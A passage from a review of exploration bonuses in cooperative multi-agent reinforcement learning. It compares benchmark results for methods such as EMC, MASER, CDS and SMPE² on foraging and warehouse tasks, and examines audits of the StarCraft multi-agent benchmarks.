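| Warehouse, tiny, 4 agents | 11.73 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 6.87 → 12.09 | 11.73 → 27.37 |
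| Warehouse, small, 4 agents | 0.94 → 0.05 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 1.38 → 0.17 | 0.94 → 4.11 |
| Pressure Plate, 4 agents | −652 → −4,518 | −211 → −88 | −282 → −3,051 | −652 → −1,926 |
| Pressure Plate, 6 agents | −5,184 → −12,348 | −3,462 → −5,257 | −547 → −9,221 | −5,184 → −8,068 |

The result most damaging to the bonuses is in the first row, a small foraging task with a sparse reward. All three backbones succeeded at least some of the time, but adding any of the four bonuses reduced the score to zero. The bonuses also did not help backbones that were failing at foraging. On an 11×11 grid with three agents, QMIX scored 0.08 and the other ten algorithms scored zero.

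CDS is the clearest exception. It beat QPLEX in all three warehouse tasks, and Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute this to its experience sharing, which it combines with a diversity bonus. But two algorithms without a bonus did comparably well in the four-agent tiny warehouse. HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO that updates the agents one after another, scored 24.07, and MAT-DEC, which uses a transformer, scored 27.85. In the small warehouse, HAPPO scored 9.69 and CDS 4.11. A team that needs a better warehouse policy could therefore do as well by changing the base algorithm.

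EOI beat MAA2C in the two tiny warehouses, though with four agents the runs varied so much that the gap may be noise. EOI nearly failed in the small warehouse.

MASER was designed for sparse rewards, but it mostly helped where the reward was already guiding the agents. Apart from a gap of 0.01 in the warehouse, it beat QMIX only in the three Spread tasks and in Pressure Plate with four agents. In Spread, agents receive a reward for progress at every step. The benchmark lists Pressure Plate as a sparse-reward task, but according to its own description, each agent receives a penalty at every step that shrinks as the agent approaches its plate.

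### Bonuses built on empty value estimates

Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the failures of EMC and MASER to their use of value estimates. When agents have hardly ever earned a reward, these estimates contain almost no information about the task, and a bonus computed from them steers the agents towards irrelevant goals.

Suppose the two robots have never lifted the bar. The true return of their current behaviour is zero everywhere, but an untrained network's estimates still differ slightly, perhaps 0.02 for an empty corner and 0.01 for the place beside the bar. MASER would then choose the corner as a subgoal and reward a robot for going there. This can be worse than no bonus, because a robot that moves at random sometimes passes the bar.

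EMC scored 0.87 on the two-agent foraging task on the 12×12 grid, which fits this account because Papadopoulos and colleagues describe that task as less sparse than the others. But MASER scored 0.01 on the same task, where QMIX alone reached 0.89, so more frequent rewards were not enough for MASER to succeed. The account also does not explain why EOI failed in foraging, since EOI's bonus does not use value estimates. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that encouraging individuality hinders agents when they must all do the same thing.

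Nobody has tested the diagnosis directly. A test could give the agents a few recorded successes at the start and check whether the value-based bonuses recover, or switch the bonus off until the first reward. Without such a test, a badly chosen intrinsic weight remains a competing explanation.

### How much weight the benchmark can bear

The benchmark's main weakness is the lack of tuning. EMC and MASER had previously been tested only on StarCraft, so their recommended settings were chosen for a different kind of task. The standard algorithms used default settings from a library whose earlier benchmark already included foraging and the warehouse. Papadopoulos and colleagues justify the lack of tuning by saying that preliminary tests showed no significant differences. But plain sums of bonus and task reward can be very sensitive to the bonus's weight, as the package-pushing experiment in the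 previous section showed. The benchmark therefore shows how published bonus methods perform on a new task without adjustment, and shows less about how they could perform after careful tuning.

Each run's score comes from its best policy near the end of training, not the average or final one. This favors unstable algorithms, since a run still scores well if its policy did well once in that period and then collapsed. It should not have hurt the bonus methods in particular, and a score of zero means that the run found nothing useful in that period.

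Papadopoulos and colleagues state that they used five seeds, but some of their results look as if they came from fewer. If one run succeeds and the others score zero, the standard deviation is √2 ≈ 1.41 times the mean with three runs and twice the mean with five. The ratio is 1.41 for both MAT-DEC's score in the two-agent warehouse (6.00 ± 8.49) and QPLEX's score in one kitchen (86.67 ± 122.57). Whatever the number of runs, averages like these mostly reflect how many runs happened to find the reward.

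The benchmark gave every algorithm the same number of steps but not the same amount of computing, and counting training time makes the comparison worse for the bonus methods. Averaged over the warehouse tasks, EMC took 19 days, its backbone QPLEX took 2 days and 17 hours, and MAA2C took 9 hours. In the time of one EMC run, a researcher could train MAA2C about 50 times with different settings or seeds.

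The benchmark also omits the bonuses that bear most directly on coordination: synergy bonuses, joint-novelty bonuses such as JIM, and rewards for influencing a teammate. Its released software includes Box Pushing, in which a large box moves only if two robots push it at the same step. Delivering the large box earns 100, delivering a small one earns 10, and a robot that pushes the large box alone loses 5. This resembles the bar task with an added penalty for failed coordination, but Papadopoulos and colleagues reported no scores for it.

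### A newer bonus on the same tasks

*Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (ICML 2025) introduces SMPE², a bonus method built on MAA2C. Each agent learns to reconstruct the useful parts of its teammates' observations from its own. The compressed description it uses for this, called a *belief*, is also an input to its policy. Learned filters drop details that the agent cannot infer or that do not help it earn reward.

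The bonus is the usual 1/√n, but n counts the agent's visits to similar beliefs instead of to raw observations. The paper calls this exploration adversarial because an agent that finds an unfamiliar situation also gives its teammates' models something hard to reconstruct, which should improve those models. The bonus still measures local novelty, since each belief depends on one agent's observation, but unlike an ordinary local count, it uses beliefs that training has shaped around what the teammates know.

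The scores come from six seeds and appear only as learning curves. SMPE² fully solved two foraging tasks that the benchmark had left unsolved. One was the 11×11 task on which ten of the eleven algorithms scored zero. The other was a 9×9 task with three agents, on which QPLEX had the best score, 0.60. SMPE² also learned more than its competitors in all three warehouse tasks.

In the ablations, agents without the bonus failed completely on the hard foraging tasks, even though they still modelled their teammates. Replacing the belief count with a standard count on raw observations reduced performance, as did removing the filters. A version built on MAPPO beat plain MAPPO on all the benchmarks tried and solved the 9×9 task almost perfectly, so the result does not depend on MAA2C.

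The intrinsic weight was 0.1 in foraging and 0.001 in the warehouse. A foraging episode lasts at most 50 steps, so a run in which every belief was new could earn 5 in bonuses, compared with 1 for collecting all the food. A warehouse episode lasts 500 steps, so the bonuses could reach 0.5, half the reward for one delivery. The weights differ by a factor of 100 between two families of sparse-reward tasks, which makes it more likely that some of the failures in the earlier benchmark came from unsuitable weights.

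SMPE² also ran much faster than MASER and EMC on the two-agent 12×12 foraging task. It took 1 hour and 13 minutes, compared with about 25 hours for MASER and almost 30 for EMC, though MAA2C took only 37 minutes.

These results are less independent of the benchmark than they appear. Kontogiannis and Vouros worked on both papers, and the second repeats the first one's explanation for why EMC and MASER fail. The warehouse comparison shows that SMPE² beats MAA2C, MAPPO and three older bonus methods. It leaves out CDS, HAPPO and MAT-DEC, which had the highest averages in the benchmark's warehouse tasks, so it doesn't show whether SMPE² beats the strongest known competitors.

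### What success in StarCraft measures

EMC and MASER did well on sparse-reward StarCraft tasks but later failed in foraging. One possible reason is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge itself, the most widely used test for cooperative algorithms. *SMACv2* (2022) describes its 14 battle scenarios, in which each unit is a separate agent with a limited view.

The opponents are much simpler than they seem. The benchmark's designers said that the game's built-in AI controlled the enemy at a "very difficult" level. *SMAClite* (2023) tested this on three scenarios by changing the difficulty while keeping the random seed fixed. The enemy units behaved identically, and the rewards of randomly acting agents matched to at least the tenth decimal place. The researchers then removed the AI player and concluded that it almost certainly never issues orders, and that the enemy units follow one scripted command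 to advance to a point and attack whatever they meet.

An opponent that always does the same thing lets a team win by memorizing a sequence of moves. According to *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), the SMACv2 researchers found that policies could win many of the original SMAC scenarios while knowing only the current time step. SMACv2 varies the scenarios so that agents must respond to what they observe. A later variant, SMAC-Hard, varies the opponent to stop algorithms from exploiting the weaknesses of static opponents, according to *HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

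Searching for one winning sequence is easier than learning to coordinate in varied situations, so an exploration bonus that helps with the first may do little for the second. This is an inference, since none of these papers compared bonus methods on the old and new versions.

Papers also choose different scenarios, so their averages are hard to compare, and a paper can omit the maps on which its method did badly. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) reports that earlier papers used 11 StarCraft maps for EMC, six for QMIX and four for DER. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a method can look strong because of the number of agents, reward shaping, an implementation detail or the seed.

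There is less evidence about football, because the audits described here concern StarCraft. Papadopoulos and colleagues group the two games together because both reward skills for countering an opposing team. In *MARPO* (2025), a new algorithm learned faster than MAPPO early in training in several football scenarios and later stayed competitive with it.

### Other recent comparisons

The ranking of algorithms on StarCraft also changes with how the agents are rewarded. MASER had earlier outperformed QMIX and several other algorithms in sparse-reward tests. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) used a stricter reward of 1 in the goal state, such as a won battle, and 0 otherwise, and found that a method that trains agents to reach a specified goal outperformed MASER. The paper notes that baselines also scored poorly in earlier work with this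 kind of reward, including the LAIES experiments. The designers of the winning method ran the comparison themselves, so it does not replace an outside test.

*Wonder Wins Ways* (2025) tests a new curiosity bonus on 15 tasks against two older bonus methods, MACE and ICES, and two standard algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX. Comparing against both groups is useful, but the researchers converted all the tasks to sparse rewards themselves and were testing their own method.

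Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, instead examined what the tasks require. They trained MAPPO and independent PPO on 37 scenarios with ten seeds and tuned the settings for each scenario. They tested no bonuses, but their protocol is stricter than the one Papadopoulos and colleagues used.

Memory improved the return significantly in only 16 of the 37 scenarios, including all 12 StarCraft-like ones. In the others, agents that reacted only to their current observation did about as well, although the tasks are supposed to require agents to infer what they cannot see. This is consistent with the finding about time steps, because agents can also use memory to count steps.

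Tessera and colleagues also measured whether agents' actions at the same step depend on each other:

$$I(A_i; A_j \mid O_i, O_j).$$

The measure used here is how much one agent's action reveals about its partner's action once both agents' observations are known. It was above the level expected by chance in 24 scenarios, including all five from the original Overcooked, but in none of the three modelled on the revised StarCraft benchmark. The paper concludes that combat in those three scenarios depends more on moving into position in sequence than on acting at the same moment.

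If so, even the improved StarCraft tests may be a poor guide to tasks like lifting a bar. But the measure describes what these two algorithms learned rather than what the task requires, and it misses one kind of joint action. If both robots can see that both grippers are closed, and each always pulls when it sees this, their observations already predict both actions, so the pair would score zero on the measure even though they lift the bar every time.
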